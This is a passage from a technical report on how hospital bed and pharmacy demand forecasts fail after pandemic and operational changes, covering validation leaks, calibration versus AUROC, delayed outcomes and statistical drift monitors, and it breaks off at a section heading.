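A method's accuracy before the pandemic was a poor guide to its accuracy during it. At the three adult departments, a seasonal method built into Excel had the lowest average error before the pandemic (2.18%) and the highest during it (16.69%). Part of the overall increase in error may come from the measure used, since percentage error penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, and emergency visits fell sharply in many places in spring 2020.

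Vaccine sales also became harder to predict. Angam and colleagues forecast the manufacturer GSK's monthly sales for 2018–2019 using data up to 2017, then for 2020–2021 using data up to 2019. Their basic forecasts of total six-month sales in three commercial segments were off by 8–12% before the pandemic and 10–20% during it, even though the later forecasts used two more years of training data. Among 16 individual products, this error grew for ten and shrank for six. The figures cover GSK's sales rather than the vaccines patients received, so a hospital's own use may have changed differently.

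#### The unexplained jump in Saxony

*Regional responsibility and coordination of appropriate inpatient care capacities* (Lünsmann, Polotzek and colleagues, 2022) describes DISPENSE, a forecasting tool built for the pandemic. It predicted a week ahead how many beds COVID-19 patients would occupy across 83 hospital sites in the German state of Saxony. It used a standard epidemic model that divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead. The team added groups for patients on ordinary wards and in intensive care.

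For each forecast, DISPENSE estimated three quantities from the previous eight days of data: how fast the infection was spreading, what share of infectious people went to hospital, and what share of ward patients moved to intensive care. It then held all three constant for the next week.

That assumption failed twice in autumn 2020. The number of occupied ward beds jumped after 23 October, and the number of occupied intensive care beds followed on 31 October. Recorded infections did not jump with them, and the forecasts were too low for about ten days. Lünsmann and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that infections may have shifted suddenly towards older people, or that care-home outbreaks and reduced capacity at doctors' practices sent more patients to hospital. The model had no direct input for any of these conditions.

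The second failure had a clearer cause. Saxony closed restaurants, bars and most public meeting places at the start of November. About nine days later, the intensive care forecasts became too high because they still projected the earlier growth. The error lasted about a week before the model corrected itself.

From October to December, the standard deviation of the percentage errors was 21% for ward beds and 38% for intensive care. From 19 November onwards it was 12% and 15%, but that period begins just after the second failure, so these figures reflect the tool's performance in calmer weeks.

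A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In December, DISPENSE predicted that Saxony would run out of capacity within two weeks, and on 18 December coordinators arranged to send patients to hospitals elsewhere in Germany. If such a response succeeds, occupancy stays below the forecast, so the forecast looks wrong even if the warning was correct.

#### Surgical patients in Germany

The pandemic also affected models unrelated to infection. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used 102,666 surgical cases from one German university hospital to build 269 models that predict in-hospital death after surgery. They tested the models on 4,802 cases from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May.

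Average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds rare deaths without many false alarms, fell much further, from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate stayed at about 1%, so monitoring that rate alone would not have revealed the decline in performance.

The mix of patients had changed, however. Obstetric cases rose from 19.0% to 24.6% of the total, and the share of patients for whom staff ordered blood before surgery rose from 30.9% to 37.7%. The number of units ordered was one of the models' most important inputs. It also matters to a blood bank, whose forecast would have needed to account for the new mix of operations.

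Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three ways to make the models more robust in advance: giving recent cases more weight, training only on the second half of 2019, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None prevented the decline, probably because all the training data still came from before the pandemic. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the second test period contained only 22 deaths. The team scored every model on those same deaths, so the declines in 269 models are not independent results.

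### Waves that come at the wrong time

Lockdowns suppressed other viruses as well, and some returned out of season. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* (Methi and Magnusson, 2025) checked forecasts for Norwegian children aged five and under. One forecast repeated the seasonal pattern of 2017–2019. Another added the admissions that lockdown had prevented, assuming that children who had avoided infection would fall ill the following season. The actual wave was mainly respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in young children.

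| Month | Actual admissions | Usual-season forecast | Forecast with delayed infections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 1,810 | 466 | 883 |
| December 2021 | 705 | 603 | 1,143 |
| January 2022 | 359 | 915 | 1,763 |

The forecast with delayed infections predicted the height of the peak almost exactly but put the peak two months late. Hospitals that relied on it would have expected 927 too few admissions in November and 1,404 too many in January. From August 2021 to May 2023, its average error was 346 admissions a month, compared with 276 for the usual-season forecast. Methi and Magnusson still judge it the best of their four scenarios for the height of the peak and the shape of the season. Knowing these could help a health ministry decide how much equipment to buy, but a ward manager needs to know which month the peak will come.

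Smaller timing errors have continued since the pandemic. Each week, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) forecasts flu admissions in England for the next 14 days, with ranges that should contain the actual figure 90% of the time. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the flu ranges usually contained more than 90% of the actual figures, but contained fewer in mid-November 2024, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

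Flu came early to the United States in autumn 2026. The pharmacy chain Walgreens estimated from its tests, prescriptions and sales that the season was about four weeks ahead of recent ones, according to *Should you get a flu shot now?* (Radcliffe, 2026). Hospitals admitted 4,811 flu patients in the week ending 17 October. Four weeks later, they admitted 11,734, according to IBTimes Australia's *US Flu Activity Keeps Climbing Ahead of Thanksgiving*. If a normal season followed the same curve four weeks later, a forecast based on a normal season would have predicted 4,811 admissions for that November week, 59% too low.

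A forecast of total emergency visits could miss the start of a flu wave. The 42% increase reported in *Flu's early surge sends ED visits up 42% in 1 week* (Jeffries, 2026) is presumably in visits for flu, because flu accounted for only 1.2% of emergency visits in late October, according to IBTimes Australia's *Flu Season Arrives Early as CDC Reports Rising Hospitalizations*. A 42% rise in that share adds about 0.5% to all visits, so the arrivals forecast would still look accurate while the pharmacy used antivirals much faster than usual.

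An outbreak of a new strain may be harder to forecast than a severe but ordinary winter. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* scored how predictable flu admissions in California were in each season from 2000 to 2022. Seasons with higher peaks were generally more predictable, but the two seasons around the 2009 swine flu pandemic were less predictable than their size would suggest.

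### Public surveillance data as an early warning

Hospitals can give their models an outside signal, such as infection counts from a public health agency. *Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time* describes a pilot in England in winter 2022–23. The pilot used data on children under five, specifically telephone calls about coughs and emergency visits for bronchiolitis, a chest infection. It forecast the timing and height of peaks in demand up to 28 days ahead. That winter, concern about group A streptococcus, a bacterium that can cause dangerous infections, pushed demand higher. The forecasts adapted to the new peak only after the extra demand had begun.

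Even prompt surveillance figures are out of date when an epidemic is growing quickly. According to Libnanews' *Flu in England* (2026), the rate of flu admissions in England rose by 79% in the week ending 22 November 2026, and UKHSA published the figure four days later. If growth continued at that pace, admissions were almost 40% higher by the day of publication. In the United States, HealthDay's *Flu Season Arrived Early, And Thanksgiving Could Speed It Up* (2026) used figures published six days after the week they covered. Two weeks later, the Thanksgiving holiday increased the delay to nine days for CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026).

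Official forecasts extend past this delay, but their ranges can be too wide for ordering stock. In late November, the CDC predicted between 10,900 and 41,400 flu admissions for the week ending 12 December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. A pharmacy that planned for the top of the range would buy almost four times as much as one that planned for the bottom.

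National forecasts are also less reliable for smaller areas. UKHSA's flu forecasts for 2024–25 correctly predicted whether admissions would rise, fall or stay stable over two weeks 63% of the time for England, but only 51% of the time for local health areas. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Later corrections to the data were a minor problem, changing flu figures by 4% on average. A more serious problem was that UKHSA paused its forecasts at Christmas, by agreement with their users. Flu peaked during the pause, and planners had to rely on older forecasts.

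Surveillance systems also undergo unrecorded changes. From 4 November 2020, Germany tested only people with symptoms or a proven contact, so the same number of recorded infections could represent more illness than before. England widened its flu monitoring in 2026 from selected hospitals to all acute hospital groups, but only 55 groups supplied the late November figure. A model trained on counts from the selected hospitals would need an adjustment for the wider network. In Poland, recorded norovirus cases rose by 19.3% in 2026, and a spokesman for the sanitary inspectorate told a news site that changes in testing and reporting may have contributed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wirus atakujący w kawiarniach. Wzrasta liczba zachorowań na nowowirusa* (2026).

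UKHSA's *National norovirus and rotavirus report, week 49 report* (2026) shows that English laboratories had reported 16.2% more norovirus infections than average since the season began, but hospitals had reported 47.9% fewer outbreaks than average. Hospitals may have contained the virus better than usual, or they may have left more outbreaks unreported. A supply model that used the outbreak count would treat both cases the same, although only better containment would reduce the need for gowns.

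A hospital's own patients may provide an earlier and more local signal. Duckworth and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to their model's predictions in each week. The contribution of breathing rate peaked from December 2019, probably because of flu, and again in March 2020. They suggest using such peaks as a warning of respiratory illness in the area. But they found these two peaks in old records, so nobody knows how many false warnings a live version would give.

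## Why validation scores stay high

Hospitals usually adopt a forecasting model because it did well in holdout validation, and they tend to keep it while its scores look good. But the scores can look good even when the forecasts are bad. The test records may come from conditions that no longer hold, or the measure may not capture the kind of error that an operational change produces. Sometimes the outcome used for scoring is late or distorted.

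### Testing on the old conditions

A hospital might have three years of dispensing records, all from a period when doctors followed one antibiotic protocol. If its analysts train a model on 80% of the records and test it on the rest, the score measures accuracy only under that protocol. If the hospital adopts a new protocol a week later, the score in the project file stays the same. Tripling the size of the test set would only give a more precise measure of accuracy under the old protocol.

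Testing on the latest months helps only if conditions changed during those months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, excluding any that the organisation had retrained. All four had been formally validated, but their performance fell below the validated level. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. Because the study is observational and the systems are anonymous, it can't show which changes in working practice caused the decline.

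### Random splits that leak later information

Many developers choose their test records at random, so the training set includes records from later than some of the test records. A demand model might then train on the weeks just before and after an outbreak peaks and be tested on the peak week. This is much easier than forecasting, when only earlier records are available.

Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, measured the effect of data leaks using annual data on 3,058 US counties. Their models predicted whether a county's income per person would fall in a given year. Some models had a leak, either from a random split or from inputs dated the same year as the outcome. Among random forests, the models with a leak had an average AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.708 for those without. For 2009, the year of the recession, the figures were 0.692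 and 0.442, the second of which is worse than guessing. A random split of hospital records could fail in the same way, although county incomes are very different from drug orders. If an outbreak hits every ward in one week, the training set will contain some of those wards, and the model will appear to have predicted the outbreak on the others.

Medical models show the same tendency. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) used six data sources, from cancer registries to chest X-rays. They trained models only on records available up to each past date and tested them on every later period. A conventional random split mostly gave a higher AUROC than any model a hospital could have trained at the time. The gap varied across datasets, and performance on the intensive care and liver transplant data was fairly stable.

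A random split can also lead to choosing the wrong model. On the three cancer datasets, neural networks had the best scores under random splits, but plain logistic regression overtook them once the models were about 30, 5 and 4 years old, respectively. Zhou and colleagues also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health had evaluated a model over time.

Calibration scores benefit from random splits too. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements. A logistic regression had a calibration error of 0.0051 with a random split and 0.0092 when the test data came after the training data. The effect on the study's two neural networks was less consistent.

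Splitting the data by date does not stop every leak. *bioLeak* describes a subtler one, in which an analyst prepares the inputs with quantities estimated from later observations. For example, filling gaps in 2023 with a median calculated from 2023 to 2025 gives the model some information about later demand. Hospitals also correct their records afterwards, so an old entry may contain information that nobody had on the day.

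Ötles and colleagues measured such differences for the Michigan infection model. They compared the inputs that the model received live with the research warehouse's later records for the same patients and days. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, though only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Replacing the live medication histories with the warehouse version raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the live period. Doctors often cancel or change an order after placing it, so the team switched from drugs ordered to drugs given, which are more stable in the records. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) states the general rule that a test should reproduce the information, and the delays, that exist at the moment of prediction.

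### Ranking scores that ignore the level

A clear recent example of a model scoring well but forecasting badly comes from a medium-sized hospital in Perth, Western Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need admission. It uses what the triage nurse records, such as age, urgency, main complaint and time since the last visit. Adding up the probabilities for a day's patients gives a forecast of that day's admissions.

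The team developed the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, randomly split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for choosing between model types. The team then simulated the model's use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. They kept the base model fixed and retrained two other versions, one every quarter and one every half-year, on all the data up to that point.

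| | Base model, 2016–17 | Base model, 2018–23 | Half-yearly retraining, 2018–23 | Quarterly retraining, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Accuracy | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

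Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients with similar predicted probabilities. For the base model, it almost quadrupled, and the bed error rose from nearly zero to more than seven beds a day. Yet AUROC, accuracy and even the Brier score improved, so a hospital that watched only those three would have concluded that its model was getting better.

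AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't move if every probability rises by the same amount. The bed forecast does:

> average bed error = visits per day × (average predicted probability − actual admission rate)

The test period had about 208 visits a day, so an average probability that is wrong by 3.6 percentage points gives an error of 208 × 0.036, or about 7.5 beds, close to the figure in the study. Williams and colleagues don't state whether the model predicted too many admissions or too few. It probably predicted too many in 2022, because the actual admission rate had fallen from about 30.7% in 2016–17 to 28.1%, even though patients were slightly older and their triage categories more urgent.

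The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. The mix of patients' main complaints also differed substantially from the training data in nearly every quarter. The study did not track decisions such as ward closures or new admission rules, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from operational changes.

Retraining reduced the bed error, but the error still grew over the six years while AUROC rose. The study's abstract gives the figure of 4.02 beds for quarterly retraining, but its results table and main text give it for half-yearly retraining. The discrepancy matters little because a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two schedules.

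Researchers have known about this pattern for years. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their ability to rank patients while their calibration got worse, although random forests and neural networks drifted less than most regressions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for the models of hospital-acquired kidney injury, which were trained on patients admitted in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

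The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

In the Michigan infection study, Ötles and colleagues separated the effect of changes in care from that of changes in data extraction by running the model on the 2020–21 patients twice, once with the live data and once with data extracted later from the warehouse.

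| | 2019–20, warehouse data | 2020–21, warehouse data | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The difference between the first two columns reflects changes in patients and care, and the difference between the last two reflects the data route. The new route explains the small fall in AUROC but only 0.003 of the 0.026 increase in the Brier score. The other 0.023 came from changes between the two years. The study's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to the data route, which is true of AUROC but not of the Brier score.

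The Brier scores also show a much larger problem, which is that the predicted risks were far too high. Fewer than 1% of the patients caught the infection, so a forecast of 0.6% for everyone would have scored about 0.006 in 2019–20. The model scored 0.163, so it must have given patients risk scores of around 0.4, partly because the team used each patient's highest daily score. The scores could help staff decide whom to check first, but adding them up would have predicted far too many infections.

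### Totals and averages that hide errors

In the Perth study, Williams and colleagues define bed error as the difference between predicted and actual admissions on a given day, averaged over each quarter. They don't mention taking the absolute value. Without that step, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a forecast that is 20 beds too high on Monday and 20 too low on Tuesday has an average error of zero over the two days.

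Daily errors must have cancelled out in the reported figures. Even a model with perfect probabilities could not predict the exact number of admissions each day, just as knowing that a coin is fair doesn't tell you how many heads will come up in 200 tosses. With 208 visits a day and the Brier scores in the study, chance alone would produce an average absolute error of about four beds, but the base model's error in its best quarter was 0.47. The measure therefore reflects bias in the model's predictions, a persistent tendency to predict too many or too few admissions.

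The near-zero error for 2016–17 also needs correcting, because it was probably measured on only the held-out tenth of the data. The uncertainty range around that period's AUROC is as wide as a sample of about 13,400 visits would give, which is about 18 a day. Scaled up to the whole department, the error of 0.035 beds becomes about 0.35 beds. On that basis, the error grew roughly 20-fold over the following years, rather than the 200-fold the table seems to show.

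Williams and colleagues compare their model's bias with the mean absolute error of 4.0 admissions that King and colleagues measured at University College London Hospitals. The two figures are not comparable because the London one covers eight hours rather than a day and counts every miss at its full size, whereas overestimates and underestimates offset each other in a bias. Since a mean absolute error can never be smaller than the bias, the Perth model's average daily miss was at least 7.42 beds. The retrained versions had a bias of about four beds, but their forecasts could still be off by more than four on a typical day.

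Pooling many items into one score hides errors in a different way. Pharmacy studies often use R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecast that gives the overall average every time:

> R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the overall average)

Suppose weekly use of one drug alternates between 990 and 1,010 vials, and weekly use of another alternates between 5 and 15. A forecast of 1,000 for the first and 10 for the second, repeated every week, predicts none of the ups and downs. Its R² is zero for each drug separately but 0.9997 for both together, because nearly all the variation in the pooled data is the difference between a common drug and a rare one. Any model that roughly matches each drug's average use will therefore get a high pooled R², and a simple forecast based on last year's totals would score almost as well.

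### Outcomes that arrive late

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. An annual purchasing plan can first be fully scored at the end of the year. The cancer models that Zhou and colleagues tested predict five-year survival, so their predictions for patients diagnosed this year can't be fully scored for another five years.

A validation score calculated before all the outcomes are known can be worse than no score, because the first outcomes to arrive are often the ones the change did not affect. For example, a model might predict a seven-day stay for every patient and be correct until 1 June, when a staff shortage starts keeping half of all new patients in hospital for 21 days. On 15 June, an analyst checks the model on patients admitted since 1 June who have already gone home. All of them stayed seven days, so the model has a perfect score. The ward is filling up, but the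 measured error stays at zero until the first 21-day stays end on 22 June.

In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, checks based on outcomes lagged because staff took time to establish and document those outcomes. Calibration often deteriorated before ranking detectably changed, so a team that waited for AUROC to fall would have waited even longer. Early outcome records may also change. At Michigan, most updates to the warehouse records came within 30 days of discharge, so a score calculated sooner might need revising.

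### Outcomes that the change itself alters

Late outcome data delay the discovery of a forecasting error, but distorted data may hide it permanently. If a pharmacy's records show only what it had in stock, a forecast that is too low can appear correct throughout a shortage. Bed data have the same problem if a hospital counts only the patients it admitted rather than everyone who needed a bed.

In the Perth study, Williams and colleagues counted patients whom the hospital transferred elsewhere as admissions, since many occupied a bed for hours or days before they left. Counting them as discharges, or leaving them out, gave better scores. A team that picked the definition with the best score would have built a model that missed part of the hospital's work. The model would also be vulnerable to changes in transfer policy. If the wards were full and the hospital began transferring more patients,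 recorded admissions would fall even though just as many people needed a bed.

Infection labels also depend on decisions about whom to test, as they did when blood culture bottles were rationed. If a hospital restricted the stool tests used to produce the Michigan model's labels, validation would count low risk scores as correct for infected patients who were never tested.

### Two recent pharmacy studies

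Two pharmacy forecasting papers from 2026 report high scores, and both illustrate how little such scores can reveal about an operational change.

In *The prediction of essential medicine demand using machine learning and traditional methods*, Biadigilign, Tagele and colleagues (2026) forecast the use of ten common medicines at 47 public health facilities around Gondar in Ethiopia. Their data had one figure per year for each medicine at each facility, from 2018 to 2022. The best model, a form of gradient boosting called XGBoost, had an R² of 0.87 on the test records.

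The team split these records at random, with 80% for training. For about three-quarters of the test records, the training set would contain at least one later year for the same medicine at the same facility. The test mostly measures how well a model fills gaps in a table. Biadigilign and colleagues acknowledge the leak and recommend testing in time order in future, but say that a split by date would have left too little training data. Holding out all of 2022, however, would have removed about 470 records, close to the 463 in their random test set.

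Before splitting the data, the team also removed 37 extreme values, and it acknowledges that some may have been real surges caused by outbreaks or late deliveries. Removing real surges from the test makes every model look better, because it leaves out the periods when a pharmacy most needs a forecast. The models are also scored against recorded consumption, and an earlier study cited in the paper found key medicines out of stock for an average of 30.5 days in six months. Because stockouts limit consumption, a model could match the recorded figures closely and still underestimate what patients needed.

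Even the ranking of the models is doubtful. Two models with the same R² on the same records must have the same root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) if both errors are in the same units. XGBoost and ordinary gradient boosting both had an R² of 0.87, but their reported errors were 0.18 and 0.46. The random forest's error was 74.64. The team evidently measured the models' errors on different scales, so the lower error that put XGBoost first may not show that it predicted better.

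The second paper, *A hybrid grey wolf optimized eXtreme gradient boosting-based machine learning model* (Samniang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), forecasts weekly demand for 588 medicines at two hospitals in Lamphun Province, Thailand. It also uses XGBoost, and chooses the model's inputs with a search method based on how wolves hunt in packs. It handles time better than the first paper, training on the first 80% of a 20-month period and testing on the rest, roughly the last four months. The model had an R² of 0.984 and a mean absolute error of 0.81.

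In the same paper, the team repeated the test with different split sizes and random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices), and R² stayed between 0.983 and 0.987. This result is harder to interpret because a split by date at a given size always produces the same test weeks, whatever the seed. If the seeds changed which weeks went into the test, the splits were random and had the usual leak. If they changed only the model's internal randomness, the check doesn't show how well the model predicts other periods.

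Some of the inputs may not be available when a pharmacist places an order. The weather data are archived records of past conditions, matched to each hospital by date, but a pharmacist ordering for next week has only a weather forecast. The paper also lists weekly demand as a predictor without saying which weeks it means. Demand from earlier weeks would be a normal input, but including the forecast week would give the model the value it is supposed to predict. The paper doesn't say which records the wolf-pack search used to judge the inputs, either. If they included the test weeks, the test was not independent, a problem that *Model validation in machine learning* calls adaptive test reuse.

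Pooling all 588 drugs into one score is the paper's bigger limitation. Its R² and error figures imply that weekly demand had a standard deviation of about 21 units across the test data, which lets us calculate how a drug switch would affect the score. Suppose use of one drug falls from 40 units a week to 4, its replacement gains the missing 36, and the model's forecasts stay the same, so the pharmacy runs out of the replacement. R² falls only from 0.984 to about 0.974. Mean absolute error rises from 0.81 to about 0.93, which is still lower than that of any rival model in the paper.

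The Thai results show that, if the inputs were sound, the model tracked ordinary demand at two hospitals over a few months. The Ethiopian results show that facility, medicine and year together explain much of the variation in consumption. Neither paper reports errors for individual medicines around a known change, so their scores don't show how accurate the models would be when one occurs.

### A validation design that would expose the problem

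Rolling-origin testing replays the past in order, as Rojas and Muñoz-Aguirre did month by month with the Chilean medicines. For a hospital pharmacy, it could work like this:

1. Choose a past order date and rebuild the data as they stood that day, with the usual delays and without later corrections.
2. Train the model on those data alone, repeating every step that could use later information, such as filling gaps and choosing inputs.
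3. Forecast each item for the period that the order has to cover, and save the forecasts.
4. Move to the next order date and repeat, retraining only as often as the hospital really would.

The first step is often the hardest because hospital systems overwrite old values. Ötles and colleagues call for a way to recover what a database looked like at any past moment. A hospital that can't do this can start saving dated copies now. It can also run the model every day and store its predictions without showing them to clinical staff, as the Michigan team did.

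The fourth step matters because many models go years without an update. Zhou and colleagues therefore test each model on all later periods, not just the next one. They also warn against averaging the results into one figure, since that can hide the sudden drops the test is meant to find.

The choice of score can still hide the problem. The table below shows scores for an eight-week moving average over a year that includes the switch from drug A to drug B. The scores assume that the forecasts are exact except in the eight weeks after the switch, and that a missing vial costs the hospital ten times as much as a surplus one, perhaps because of emergency deliveries.

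| Score | Result per week |
|---|---|
| Error in the total for both drugs, whole year | 0 vials |
| Mean absolute error for drug B, whole year | 31 vials |
| Mean absolute error for drug B, eight weeks after the switch | 203 vials |
| Cost-weighted error for drug A, same eight weeks | 203 cost units |
| Cost-weighted error for drug B, same eight weeks | 2,025 cost units |

All five rows describe the same forecasts. Drug B's average error over the year is less than a sixth of its error in the weeks that matter, so even a careful rolling test needs a separate score for the period after each known change. The cost weights distinguish a surplus of A, which can stay on the shelf, from a shortage of B. They should also differ between medicines, because running out of an antidote is worse than running out of a mild painkiller.

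Weighting errors by cost changes which forecast is best, as well as the score. If a missing vial costs ten times as much as a surplus one, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the quantity that would be enough in 10 weeks out of 11, rather than the average. This rule ignores that surplus stock carries over to the next week. A fuller test would feed the forecasts into the hospital's ordering rule and count the resulting stockouts and expired vials.

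Analysts should finalize the list of change dates before they look at the errors. Otherwise they may pick the weeks with the worst forecasts and then find a change to blame. They should also score similar items that did not change over the same weeks, in case all forecasts got worse at once. One switch is one event, however many weeks of error it produces, so a hospital would have to combine several switches before concluding that one model handles them better than another. Similarly, for bed forecasts, analysts should report the daily absolute error and the bias side by side, before and after each ward closure or new service.

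If the hospital's records contain too few changes, its analysts can simulate one. They can reassign 90% of one drug's recorded use to a similar drug from a chosen date onward, then run the rolling test on the altered records. This would show how many weeks each model needs to recover, though real prescribers rarely switch so neatly.

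## What statistical monitoring can detect, and how soon

A hospital can keep testing a model in use as new data arrive. A monitor that checks the model's inputs can run the same day, while one that checks its forecast errors has to wait for the outcomes. How soon either one raises an alarm depends on how large the change is, how much the data normally vary, and how many false alarms staff will tolerate.

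### Input monitors

A simple input monitor is the population stability index, which compares how records divide among categories in a baseline period and now. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use it in a monitoring system for retail demand forecasts:

> PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is category i's share of the baseline records, qᵢ is its share of the current ones, and Σᵢ sums over all categories. The index is zero when the shares are identical. If surgical patients fall from 50% of patient-days to 40%, the index is 0.04. In the formulary switch from drug A to drug B, A's share of the class falls from 89% to 9%, and the index is 3.5. Analysts often treat a value above 0.25 as a large change, but this threshold is a convention and does not account for how many records the shares come from.

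A two-sample test takes account of the number of records when it calculates how often two batches would differ at least this much by chance if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical input, such as age, by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy compares many inputs at once. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that such tests can lose power as the number of inputs grows, so a hospital needs more records to detect a change.

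Analysts can also test the model's outputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes comparing the distribution of predictions in one time window with the distribution in an earlier one. If a model's average predicted chance of admission rises from 30% to 36% within a fortnight, something about the patients or their data has probably changed. This test produces fewer irrelevant alarms because changes in inputs that the model hardly uses have little effect on it.

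Some alarms reflect changes in the data feed more than changes in the patients. *Bayes Watch* (2023) applied a change detection method to data from a palliative-care model at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The method found a major break in early June 2020, which Mayo's researchers already knew about, and identified the variables that had stopped varying. It also found a subtler break in late February that would have justified an investigation if the method had been running then.

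Small samples seriously limit what monitoring can detect in practice. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. With 4,000 images, their combined test of images and model outputs detected a 40% increase in male patients. With 500 images, it detected none of the increases they tried. A large radiology department may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. Sensitivity also varied by patient group, for reasons the team could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

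### Changes that leave the inputs alone

An input monitor cannot detect a change that alters only the relation between inputs and outcome, such as a switch between two protocols with identical inputs. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time after such a switch, no matter how many records it uses.

Testing the model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from the same inputs. Dolin and colleagues explain that to detect this kind of concept shift, the analyst has to examine inputs and outcomes together.

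Pharmacy forecasts are a partial exception, since most of them use recent consumption as an input. When a protocol cuts weekly use from 100 vials to 40, the lower figure enters the model's data a week later, and an input monitor can react to it. But the monitor then depends on recorded outcomes, which arrive with their usual delays. During a shortage, those records are also censored, because limited supply can keep consumption below demand.

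Input monitors can also raise an alarm when the model is working well. In the X-ray study, the combined test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's AUROC stayed roughly flat. The model may still have become less accurate, because AUROC can miss real declines in performance. An input alarm is a reason to check the forecasts, which still requires data on outcomes.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

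*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed hospital test of an input monitor. The test used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model is a neural network that estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. It updates the estimate every 24 hours from 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

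The team's detector uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the network's predictions for a reference group of patients with its predictions for a more recent group. The team chose to apply this test to the predictions because that combination performed best on data they had deliberately altered. To follow changes over time, they repeated the comparison every day on the latest 14 days of patients, a window slightly longer than the average stay.

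Two of the shifts came from changes in how often one hospital tested for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. One shift dates from about 2015 and the other from about 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP shift, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer shift. These drops could occur without any change in the patients. The paper does not link the shifts to a particular decision, but a new ordering rule or a change of habit could have caused them, and neither would appear among the model's inputs.

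The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals made another laboratory change in February 2015, adopting a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The upgrade may not have affected the model's predictions, or it may have changed what a given result meant for a patient's risk without changing the predictions, and the detector would find no shift in either case.

Whether the detector found a shift during the pandemic depended on the length of the time window. It found no significant shift when the team compared all patients from the pandemic period with earlier patients. With a 14-day window, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months had apparently diluted a disturbance that lasted a few weeks. However, daily testing would also produce false alarms on three or four days a year at the significance threshold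 of 0.01, which worked best for updating the model. Those days would probably come in clusters, since each window shares 13 of its 14 days with the one before.

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that during the pandemic this raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that never changed. Updating probably helped, but the reported size of the gain is unreliable. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have needed a score of 0.56 or less, close to random ranking, and the updated one would have needed to be almost perfect. Yet in the same paper they also report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model across several groups of diagnoses.

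### Control charts and tracking signals

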